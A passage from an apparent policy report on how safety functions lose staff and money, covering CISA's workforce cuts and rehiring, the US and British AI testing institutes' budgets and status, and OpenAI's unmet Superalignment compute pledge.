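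Whether evaluation passes the test depends partly on which other activities are assumed to continue. The Justice Department gives the example of air traffic controllers, whose work is an emergency function only if aircraft are flying. In short shutdowns, agencies have assumed that the private economy carries on, so the controllers keep working. By the same reasoning, evaluation is urgent if a laboratory plans to release a model next week whether or not anyone has tested it, but a laboratory that suspends releases can send its evaluators home for a while with much less risk. The Justice Department did not settle whether agencies should make the same assumption in a long shutdown, when people might have time to find alternatives.

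### The loss of a third of the staff

Most of the people who left CISA from early 2025 did not return, whereas furloughed employees usually do once funding resumes. About 1,000 people left in the first months of Trump's second term, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. Around 600 of them accepted a buyout, and almost all the senior officials left.

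The government also dismissed probationary employees, including members of the red teams. Probationary employees are new to their posts and easier to remove, so the dismissals do not necessarily mean that anyone had ranked red-team work as unimportant. Some of CISA's remaining staff reportedly moved to immigration enforcement.

The shutdowns added to the losses. On 10 October 2025, ten days into the first, DHS confirmed that it was laying off CISA staff as part of "getting CISA back on mission", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Shutdown Layoffs Hit Homeland's Cybersecurity Agency* (2025). MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees* reports that more employees resigned during the 76-day shutdown in 2026.

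The published figures count different things, which makes the scale of the cut harder to follow.

| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | About 3,300 | Employees |
| 31 May 2025 | 2,540 | Employees |
| Budget request for fiscal 2026 | 2,649 | Positions the administration proposed to keep |
| January 2026 | 2,389 | Employees |
| June 2026 | About 2,800 | Employees CISA "probably needs", according to the homeland security secretary |

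The fall from 3,300 to 2,389 is about 28%. Later departures brought it closer to the "one-third" that members of Congress usually quote.

By January 2026 CISA employed 260 fewer people than the number of positions the administration had asked to keep. Agencies always have some vacancies, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but CISA was still smaller than its critics in the administration had proposed. Buyouts make it more likely that cuts will go further than planned, because managers can't be sure how many people will accept or which ones. As with a hiring freeze, the most employable people may leave first.

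### Budget requests and the "core mission"

The administration asked Congress to cut 1,083 of CISA's 3,732 positions in fiscal 2026 and another 867, equivalent to about 766 full-time employees, in fiscal 2027. Many of the positions were already empty, which helps explain how the administration could propose cuts while CISA was trying to hire.

Reports give different figures for the proposed 2027 cut. MeriTalk, which cites CISA's detailed request, puts the overall reduction at $386 million, including the savings from the 867 positions. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns’* puts the White House's proposed cut at around $700 million. Neither report gives the baseline budget for its figure.

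The two reported cuts differ by a little over $300 million, and most of that gap may come from measuring them against different starting budgets. CISA had about $3 billion when Trump returned to office, and a bill in January 2026 would have given it $2.6 billion. A cut measured from the higher budget would look about $400 million larger. The two reported cuts should not be treated as the ends of a range.

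The administration justified the cuts by separating CISA's core mission, defending federal networks and coordinating with critical infrastructure operators, from the rest of its work. Two functions were largely or wholly outside that core.

CISA had advised state and local officials on election security and supported a centre through which election offices shared information about threats. The administration ended support for the centre in 2025 and proposed closing the whole election security programme in the 2027 budget. The 2027 request would also have cut 120 of the 145 positions and more than $50 million from the stakeholder engagement division, which ran voluntary partnerships with companies, local authorities and foreign governments.

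The White House's main reason for the cuts was political. It accused CISA of taking part in a "Censorship Industrial Complex", a reference to the agency's work on misinformation. Kristi Noem, then the homeland security secretary, told Congress that the election programme had infringed the free speech rights of Trump's supporters. The White House also wanted to merge security advisers and programmes it considered redundant. CISA argued that cutting the engagement division would concentrate resources on its legal duties as national coordinator and on its work with the agencies responsible for each sector of infrastructure.

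Critics trace the ranking to the 2020 election. CISA contradicted Trump's false claims of widespread fraud, and he dismissed its first director, Christopher Krebs, for doing so. In CyberScoop's *Across party lines and industry, the verdict is the same*, a former official who left in 2025 said the agency had "uniquely a target on its back". Nextgov's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain ‘sufficient’ staffing levels* (2026) points out that election systems also count as critical infrastructure, which CISA has a statutory duty to protect. The administration therefore defined CISA's core mission more narrowly than Congress had in law.

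The treatment of stakeholder engagement is harder to defend on the administration's own terms, because coordinating with infrastructure operators was part of the core mission and the engagement division handled much of the contact with them. CISA may have been able to move the important contacts to other divisions and drop the rest. To judge whether it could, an outsider would need to know which contacts produced useful warnings and who would maintain them afterwards. Bank regulators require a similar analysis of dependencies.

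An AI laboratory could make the same mistake with a team that talks to regulators and outside researchers. Managers might see the team as public relations, but responders rely on its contacts to warn other companies.

### What Congress changed

In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators agreed a DHS funding bill that countered some of these changes. It set aside $39.6 million for election security, including an adviser in each CISA region and the information-sharing centre that the administration had stopped supporting. It also provided money to fill "critical" positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS spending bill bolsters staffing at CISA, FEMA, Secret Service* (2026).

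Another clause barred CISA from cutting so far that it "lacks sufficient staff to effectively carry out its statutory missions", as quoted in Briefly's *CISA budget bill would require agency to maintain 'sufficient' staffing levels*. This resembles a funding floor, but without a number. CISA's leaders could claim that any level of staffing was sufficient, and a critic would have to prove that some duty had gone undone. The clause also required staffing in line with what the bill's funding would pay for, which is easier to check.

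Congress did not pass a full-year DHS appropriation before the money ran out in February. The dispute was about immigration enforcement, but it affected CISA because the agency shares a funding bill with the border agencies. Congress passed a DHS appropriation on 30 April, seven months into the fiscal year. The January bill shows what negotiators were willing to protect at that point, but it is not evidence of what the final act required.

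A safety function can therefore lose funding in a dispute unrelated to its value. At a laboratory, this could happen to an evaluation team funded through a product division that misses its targets.

### Rehiring

In a memo of 5 November 2025, CISA's acting director at the time, Madhu Gottumukkala, wrote that staff cuts had limited the agency's ability to support national security priorities. He put the vacancy rate at about 40% across key mission areas, according to Cybersecurity Dive. IT Brew's *CISA to prioritize new hires in 2026* (2025) reports that he wanted to hire by the end of fiscal 2026, with priority for state cybersecurity coordinators and regional advisers. The 2027 budget request nevertheless described some security advisers as redundant.

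By June 2026 Andersen had a plan to hire 329 "mission-critical" staff and expected to make about 180 provisional offers by the end of the month. The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, wanted about 600 recruits but did not intend to restore every lost position. MeriTalk's *Mullin: DHS Plans to Rebuild CISA Workforce After Director Confirmation* reports that he told Congress the rebuilding would take about twelve months, perhaps longer, after the Senate confirmed a new director. In September about 250 prospective employees were still waiting for security clearance.

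On 25 November 2026 the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to mission-critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others "in the coming months". Hiring limits no longer applied to CISA, according to MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push*. A figure given at a congressional hearing six days before the announcement put CISA's staffing nearly 1,000 below its January 2025 level.

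If that figure already included the new recruits, CISA had about 2,300 employees, and another 400 would bring it to about 2,700, assuming nobody else leaves. That would be close to Mullin's estimate of what it needs but about 600 short of its former size.

Most of the first departures took place within a few months. About eighteen months later, CISA had recruited roughly one person for every five who had left. The agency caused some of the delay by waiting until June 2026 to make its large round of offers. The rest came from steps that managers cannot easily shorten, such as finding qualified candidates and waiting for clearances. AI laboratories don't usually need government clearances for their staff, but they do have to recruit from a small pool of specialists and teach them an unfamiliar system.

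The way people left may also make it harder to replace them. Richard Forno, a cybersecurity academic quoted by Bhakta, doubts that specialists will want to join the government after seeing how it treated its employees. Democratic congressman James Walkinshaw has made a similar point about officials who publicly criticised the agency and pushed people out. These are predictions, and the 200 recruits show that CISA can still attract some people. It is not known how experienced the recruits are compared with the staff who left.

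Andersen expects AI to change the minimum skills that CISA needs, so refilling every old post might soon leave it with the wrong staff. The argument would be stronger if CISA had worked out which skills it wanted before it lost people. The buyouts and the dismissal of probationary employees did not target people whose skills were going out of date.

### The service review

Before the departures of early 2025, nobody appears to have published an analysis of which CISA functions could shrink safely. The later budget requests named programmes to close and gave reasons for preferring some functions over others, but those reasons were not estimates of what would happen when a programme stopped. In August 2026 five Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditors, to investigate. *House Democrats ask GAO to study CISA workforce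 cuts* (Geller, 2026) reports their complaint that Congress did not know enough about the changes.

The lawmakers want GAO to find out how CISA's workforce has changed over five years, including its size, composition, location and use of contractors. They also want to know which programmes the cuts affected and how, what data CISA collects for workforce planning, and whether it uses the data to match staff to its priorities. A manager would need most of this information before making a targeted cut.

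CISA announced its own review of its core services on 26 October 2026, as part of a strategy for the years to 2030. It will begin the review within 60 days, produce a plan for carrying out the strategy and measuring results within 180 days, and report on progress within a year, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. The plan is due in late April 2027, about two years after the first wave of departures. The 60-day deadline is only for starting the review, according to The Vanguard USA's *CISA 2030 strategy drops all-hazards, orders service review* (2026).

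The strategy ranks infrastructure mainly by how much damage its failure would do to public safety, the economy and national security. Shutdown law gives more weight to how soon the harm would come. A system whose failure would be catastrophic but is not imminent should therefore rank high under the strategy, yet most of the staff who help protect it could still be furloughed in the next shutdown.

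CISA has not said which services will receive less. The strategy relies heavily on cooperation with industry, regional offices and local advisers, and includes work with international partners. Much of this work overlaps with the engagement work that was ranked outside the core mission in the 2027 request. The review could still lead to cheaper ways of doing it, but CISA may also need people whose posts it has already given up.

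### Evidence of lost capability

The fall in staff numbers and the end of federal support for the election information centre are well documented. Andersen's testimony also establishes that CISA reduced its proactive work during the 2026 shutdown. Gottumukkala's memo comes closest to an official admission of lasting damage. In it, he said that the staff cuts had limited what CISA could do. He had a reason to stress the shortage, because he was explaining a hiring plan to his staff, but he was also criticising the results of his own administration's policy.

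CISA has not publicly accepted that its work has suffered. When IT Brew asked about the memo, a spokeswoman said the agency was carrying out its statutory mission and delivering timely threat intelligence. She declined to discuss staffing.

Outside accounts of CISA are mostly negative. CyberScoop interviewed people in both parties and in industry, many anonymously, who thought CISA had declined even in its core work. Some organisations reportedly now turn to consultants or industry groups for help they used to get from CISA. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, said many of the "best and brightest" had left. His view carries some weight because he had little political reason to criticise the administration. Some of those interviewed were more optimistic about the agency's future.

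Former officials also question CISA's capacity to advise on AI. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios for *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) that CISA lacked the "bench strength" to help policymakers understand the changing threat. The administration gave CISA new AI duties the following month, so it evidently still saw a role for the agency, but this does not show that CISA has the staff to perform them. CISA's 2030 strategy commits it to lead the assessment of technologies such as AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *From AI to 6G* (2026), but the document is only ten pages long and gives AI little space.

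None of these accounts identifies an attack that succeeded because CISA had too few people. That is weak evidence that the cuts were harmless, since an agency with fewer analysts may detect fewer attacks. A better test would compare CISA's work before and after the cuts, using measures such as the number of red-team exercises it ran, the weaknesses it found in them and the time it took to warn the owners of affected networks.

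## The US and British AI testing institutes: funding, status and output

CISA has lost staff, and the US government's AI testing centre has also declined, although Congress gave it the same amount of funding three years running. In 2026 the centre lost two directors and stopped publishing its assessments of AI models.

The US centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. It mainly evaluates AI models, under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work with a much larger budget, under a system that plans spending several years ahead.

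### From AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US and British governments created their institutes in late 2023 (Meyer, 2025, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*). The US body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In February 2025, a month after Trump returned to office, news outlets reported that his administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees.

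The government planned to dismiss probationary staff at the US institute, and also dismissed probationary staff at CISA. Most of the institute's employees were on probation because it was new, and Meyer wrote that the cuts might end it. Axios could not tell whether the administration objected to the institute's work or had picked the people easiest to dismiss.

The reported figure of 500 job cuts refers to a plan, not actual job losses. The US AI Safety Institute survived, and in June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A year later, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* described it as small but widely thought to have some of the best technical staff in Washington.

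A rule that removes the newest staff first disadvantages any function that has only just started, even though the rule looks neutral. A laboratory that followed it would probably lose a larger share of a new safety team than of an established product team.

Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and by November the centre had taken its present name to match. The administration could rename the centre and redefine its purpose without a vote because no act of Congress had set it up.

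### Ten million dollars a year

The centre received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as "up to" $10 million, so the full amount was not guaranteed.

A flat budget can amount to a cut if costs rise. At an illustrative rate of 10% a year, the centre's $10 million in 2026 would buy only what about $8.3 million bought in 2024. Salaries are a particular problem. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources", since the experts it needs can easily earn more in private companies.

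According to Transformer, the centre had about $15 million in 2026, made up of its appropriation and half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal computer systems. After the two years, the centre's funding falls back to $10 million a year, and repaying the loan in full would take an amount equal to a full year's appropriation. A loan suits a one-time purchase, such as equipment, better than continuing work such as evaluation.

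### H.R. 9363

The AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) would establish the centre in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House Science Committee approved it a week later by 29 votes to 0. The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, double the current appropriation but only a third more than the centre had in 2026 with the loan.

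Obernolte himself called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, explaining that nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. Transformer also reports that a House rule stops bills from allocating more to an agency than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both may explain the withdrawal. Party opposition was evidently not the problem, because the committee's Republican chairman also wanted a higher figure and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

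According to the House Science Committee's record of the meeting, members voted to expand the centre's work to include standards for AI agents, research on explaining how models reach their outputs, and assessments of AI systems that do AI research on their own. In the terms of the invented laboratory above, they raised the function's minimum level but left its budget at $20 million.

Obernolte also withdrew an amendment on hiring. The bill lets the centre appoint up to 15 experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the vice president's. The centre could hire others under those rules, but these 15 posts are the most likely to compete with an offer from an AI company.

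*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill had still not reached the House floor and that Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December. The combined package grew out of a draft, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2029. In late November, Obernolte still hoped to pass the package before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026).

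Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and a member has to reintroduce them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers. A new version might be more generous, given Lofgren's position, but it would have to start again in committee. The partnership behind the package may also be weakening. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who drafted it with Obernolte, was reportedly reworking its main safety bill and might go ahead without him.

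### Authorisation and appropriation

H.R. 9363 is an authorisation, which sets up a body or programme but does not fund it. In the text that Obernolte put to the committee, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the $20 million a year is "authorized to be appropriated", so Congress may provide the money but doesn't have to. Congress could legally give the centre $10 million again, or give it nothing, in which case the centre would still exist in law but have no staff.

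The authorised sum does not guarantee funding, but it can limit it. House rules allow a member to object to an appropriation that exceeds the authorised sum, although the House often waives those rules. This is one reason the choice between $20 million and $100 million matters. Some statutes set a minimum level of funding, but H.R. 9363 does not.

Congress can also fund the centre without authorising it, as it has for three years. The bill would mainly protect the centre from being closed, which a commerce secretary can now do by administrative order. Under the bill, the secretary would have to maintain the centre, appoint a director within three months, and send Congress a yearly report on its budget, goals and any staff shortage. The report would give Congress some warning if the centre began to shrink. Transformer adds that a secure legal position might help the centre attract staff.

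The security would be temporary, because the law would expire five years after it took effect. If Congress passed it in December 2026, the centre's legal basis would end in December 2031, about three months into the last fiscal year for which the bill authorises money.

The bill also does little to protect the centre's output. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and would need a company's consent to publish information from it. These provisions would not have prevented the changes of 2026. A duty to publish within a set time, with an exception for dangerous details, would have made the halt in June much harder to impose.

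### Less output on the same budget

In April 2026 the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had worked at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, and some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with the company. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. By November the head of NIST was also the centre's acting director, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

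Publication stopped in June. The AI security order that Trump signed on 2 June gave CISA some of its new duties. It also asks developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary government review before release. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that CISA is to develop the classified tests with the Treasury and the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence.

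The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. Hindustan Times carried the report as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Five months later, the centre had not resumed publication.

Testing continued inside the government, so both a budget and a count of the models tested would show a working evaluation function. It is less clear whether anyone used the results. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, from public use. The centre seems to have tested the technology only days before. According to Transformer, the decision resulted from a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members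 and business leaders, and the centre's findings had little effect on it.

The centre had access to the model and could test it, but it had no power to make anyone consider the findings before deciding. This differs from the loss of authority in which managers refuse to let evaluators see a model. An AI laboratory could check for the centre's weakness by asking whether an evaluation had changed any of its last few releases.

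Now that the centre has stopped publishing its assessments, university researchers and smaller companies can no longer learn from them or check them for mistakes. Members of Congress, who began asking in August why the reports had stopped, also have less evidence of what the $10 million buys. That could weaken the centre's case in a later budget round, even if its testing is as good as before.

### The dispute over White House control

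There are reasonable security arguments for tighter control. Publishing details of how well a model breaks into networks might help attackers choose their tools. Some tests also depend on secret information, such as details about weapons, that a civilian centre could not publish. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

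These reasons justify withholding particular details, but not stopping every assessment. The centre could publish general findings and give a classified version to people with clearance. Some officials thought the executive order had given a new group work that the centre was already doing, and they saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluation.

In November the Associated Press, citing two former officials who spoke anonymously, reported that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people see an advantage in this, because being closer to the president might make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money. Kratsios, who already favours giving it more resources, works in the White House.

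The money would still have to come from Congress, where Trump's opponents will have a majority from January. Democrats on the Science Committee have supported a larger budget for the centre, but they might be less willing to fund it if they saw it as an arm of the president's office.

Critics mainly fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. The Associated Press gives no example of an altered finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice one while publication is suspended. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, also objects to treating model safety as a national security matter, because he thinks it encourages secrecy and draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

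Contact with the White House is not improper in itself, and H.R. 9363 would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The reported arrangement is more worrying because it is informal. If someone asks staff to soften a finding, they have no written limit to cite and no permanent director to refuse on their behalf.

Congress might also give the work to another agency. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to let the NSA examine powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days, extendable by another 30. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. A shortage of evaluators would then lead to the release of untested models, so the NSA would need enough staff for its busiest months.

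H.R. 9363 would not prevent another agency, such as the NSA, from taking over the most important reviews while CAISSI kept its legal status and its $10 million. Evaluation might even improve, since the NSA's reviews would be compulsory, but the public would probably learn less about the results.

### How much more Britain spends

Transformer wrote in July 2026 that the British institute had almost six times the funding of its US counterpart. The Associated Press wrote in November 2026 that the British budget was about eight times that of the US centre. The two reports use different US figures.

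| Report | US funding counted | British budget as a multiple | Implied British budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, July 2026 | About $15 million in 2026, including half of the loan | Almost 6 | A little under $90 million a year |
| Associated Press, November 2026 | $10 million a year, without the loan | About 8 | About $80 million a year |

Both ratios therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Neither report gives the sum in pounds or names the British financial year, so the last column is only a calculation from rounded ratios. The ratio of eight is better for comparing regular funding, because the US loan is temporary, while the ratio of six better reflects what the two bodies could spend in 2026.

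The British institute has more than three times as many staff as the US one, according to Transformer. Given the difference in their budgets, it has somewhat less than twice as much money per employee, which it could spend on higher salaries or more compute.

The British institute's findings also appear in public more often. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, each company published a document describing its tests. Both documents list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the US centre found. The documents are imperfect evidence of which institute did better work, because the companies chose what to include and the US centre may have shared findings privately. But they show that a government tester can help find security flaws and still have some of its results published.

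The British institute is at least as close to political power as the American one. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. Evidently, neither these ties nor the lack of a permanent director has to stop an institute from publishing.

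The institute has no direct regulatory powers either. Transformer attributes its greater influence partly to its partnerships with other agencies and to how its work informs regulation. A larger budget probably helps, because partners have more reason to consult a body that can test models quickly. But money alone would not give the US centre the same influence on government decisions.

### What multi-year money protects

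The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and gets its money from the department's budget. The Treasury sets departments' budgets in spending reviews that cover several years, and its 2025 review fixed limits for day-to-day spending up to March 2029. Parliament still votes on the money every year, but a government with a majority can expect to win, so a British department does not face the kind of shutdown that closed much of CISA for 76 days.

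An institute with a multi-year budget can more easily offer a specialist a three-year post or start research that will produce no results in the first year. It can also sign a longer contract for compute, which is often cheaper than renting by the month. CAISI has to plan around a budget that Congress sets each year, often late.

The protection applies first to the department's total budget, so ministers can move money from the institute to another programme without changing that total, unless the Treasury has ring-fenced the institute's share. A ring-fence would block such transfers during the settlement, but it would not help if the institute's costs rose faster than the Treasury had assumed. This is a real risk because the institute competes with AI companies for staff and compute.

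The Treasury intends to hold a spending review every two years, so the next one, in 2027, can revise the last year of the present budgets. A new government could hold a review sooner or announce emergency cuts. The institute has no statute of its own, so ministers could merge or close it by administrative decision, much as a US commerce secretary could close CAISI.

Ministers can also change what the money pays for. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it announced that the institute would no longer work on bias or disinformation spread by AI. A multi-year settlement does not protect a subject that ministers remove from the institute's remit, since they can spend the same money on the remaining subjects.

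## OpenAI: a compute pledge and the fate of its safety teams

A company can also promise several years of resources for its safety work, but outsiders have no vote on its budget and seldom see the figures. OpenAI made such a promise in July 2023 and, ten months later, dissolved the team that was supposed to benefit most.

### The wording of the pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team that would work out how to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system more capable than all humans combined. The company hoped to solve the problem within four years. The Superalignment team planned to build an automated researcher about as able as a human one, then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work. OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

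The words "to date" tied the promise to the capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount promised would not grow with the company. "Secured" is vaguer, since it could cover chips on order as well as chips already running.

The announcement was also unclear about who would get the compute. In the subheading, OpenAI mentioned the new team and promised the compute "to this effort" in the same sentence. Further down, it dedicated the compute to the whole problem of making superintelligent systems follow human intent, and expected "many teams to contribute". It treated safety work on current models such as ChatGPT as separate.

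The company also gave no schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said nobody ever explained how to calculate the 20%. That person could think of three readings. The table shows what each would mean if OpenAI had 100 units of compute in July 2023.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
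| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Most of it in the last year | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 |

A constant 20% is four times as much compute as either alternative. If OpenAI meant to provide most of the compute at the end, the team could have received almost none until July 2026 without OpenAI breaking the pledge.

### What the team received

Half a dozen people told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%. It had an allocation in the company's ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassesses every quarter. Researchers can ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but the company's leaders routinely turned the team down. The team published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas.

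In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that the team had received between 1% and 2% of OpenAI's compute, less than the company had pledged. Their report, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*, attributes the figure to four people who had worked on the team or closely with it. One researcher said most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, which had the worst chips. The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which the company disputes. When Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, complained to the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, she reportedly told him that the commitment had never been realistic.

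Most of these sources are anonymous, and some may have spoken to both publications, so the two reports are not fully independent. Leike, however, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

The evidence that the team got far less than 20% is therefore fairly strong, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge. An allocation of 1% or 2% in the first year could be consistent with the pledge if most of the compute was meant to come at the end, but Murati's reported remark suggests that nobody planned to provide the rest.

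The New Yorker's percentage probably refers to OpenAI's compute at the time, which may have been larger than in July 2023. If it had doubled, the team would have had the equivalent of 2 to 4 of the original 100 units, still less than the 5 a year it would have received under an even spread.

One of Kahn's sources said the team had been short of compute from the start. Five said the problem got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist and the team's other leader, had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work. Several sources said that without him, nobody on the team had enough influence to argue successfully for its share of compute. A written quarterly allocation would have made the team less dependent on Sutskever's influence.

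### OpenAI's answer

In July 2024 five U.S. senators wrote to Altman to ask whether and how OpenAI would honour the commitment or, if it would not, what percentage of its compute was going to safety research (U.S. Senate, 2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reports that OpenAI replied that it would uphold the 20% promise over multiple years. OpenAI also maintained that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not one team. Altman repeated this in a post that NDTV reproduces, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

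OpenAI had some basis for this, because it said in the original announcement that it expected other teams to contribute. But it promised the compute for controlling superintelligence. "Safety efforts" is a much wider category that could include release tests and misuse filters for ChatGPT, which OpenAI would have had to run anyway.

Altman's post also left out "secured to date". Taken literally, his wording commits OpenAI to a share of all the compute it owns or rents, a far larger promise than the original fixed quantity. The reply did not give the percentage the senators had asked for, so they could not tell which version the company was following.

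The four years end in July 2027. If the promise covers only the compute OpenAI had in July 2023, the company could still keep it, possibly without much difficulty, because it has grown and the same amount is now a smaller share of its resources.

### A fixed amount, a fixed share and a floor

Suppose a laboratory has 100 units of compute and considers three pledges to safety. It could promise a fixed amount of 20 units, which is 20% of today's compute. It could promise a fixed share of 5% of the compute it has each year. Or it could set a funding floor of 5 units, the amount a 5% share provides today.

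| Total compute | Fixed amount of 20 units | Fixed share of 5% | Floor of 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (today) | 20 units (20%) | 5 units (5%) | At least 5 units (5%) |
| 1,000 | 20 units (2%) | 50 units (5%) | At least 5 units (0.5%) |
| 80 | 20 units (25%) | 4 units (5%) | At least 5 units (6.25%) |

If a laboratory pledges 20% of its present compute to safety, that fixed amount will be only 2% of the total once compute has grown tenfold. A pledge of 5% of future compute provides more once total compute has more than quadrupled. A company that expects to grow that much would therefore eventually give safety more by promising the 5% share, although the 20% pledge sounds four times as generous.

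When total compute falls from 100 units to 80, the fixed share reduces safety's compute from 5 units to 4. The floor keeps it at 5 units, which raises safety's share to 6.25%. The floor makes little difference to the rest of the laboratory, whose compute falls from 95 units to 75, a cut of 21% instead of 20%.

The laboratory could combine the two by promising whichever is larger, 5% of the total or 5 units. That works for the first downturn but may not for a later one. If the laboratory grows to 1,000 units and then shrinks to 800, the 5% share falls from 50 units to 40, and a floor of 5 units is far too low to help. Managers would have to raise the floor as the company grows, for example to the amount that safety received the year before. But a floor that can only rise could reserve more compute than safety needs, since evaluators may find ways to run the same tests with less.

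Outsiders need different information to check each kind of pledge. To check a fixed amount, they need the size of the original quantity and a schedule for delivering it. OpenAI's pledge included neither. To check a fixed share, they need each quarter's safety compute and total compute, and a rule on whether the total includes chips that serve customers. A company may not want competitors to know its total, so an auditor might have to check the share in confidence. To check a floor, an auditor needs to know only the promised minimum, how much compute safety teams could use each quarter, and who may suspend the floor.

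All three pledges need a definition of safety work and a way to account for chip quality. Suppose half of a laboratory's 100 chips are old and half are new, and each new chip does three times as much work as an old one. Together they can do the work of 200 old chips, so a safety team with 5 old chips has 5% of the chips but only 2.5% of the capacity. If the New Yorker's source is right about the oldest cluster, a simple count of chips could have overstated how much compute Superalignment received.

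A record of refused compute requests would also help auditors. If managers refuse a request from a safety team that has received less compute than scheduled, an auditor can identify the breach without knowing anything about the company's other work.

### Where the people and tasks went

OpenAI dissolved Superalignment in May 2024, the same week Sutskever and Leike announced their departures. The company moved the remaining 25 or so people to other jobs. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI folded the team into broader research.

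Some of the original task may have been lost in the move. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike by calling for "rigorous testing" and a "very tight feedback loop". Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing models under development and less on theoretical methods for controlling future ones.

Reassigned staff may still leave. Leike told the New Yorker that the team, which OpenAI had now given up, had been "a pretty effective retention tool". In August, Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that OpenAI had lost nearly half the staff who worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as any person.

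In October 2024, OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The team's members moved to other departments. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned after more than six years at the company. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and cited limits on what he could publish as one reason for leaving.

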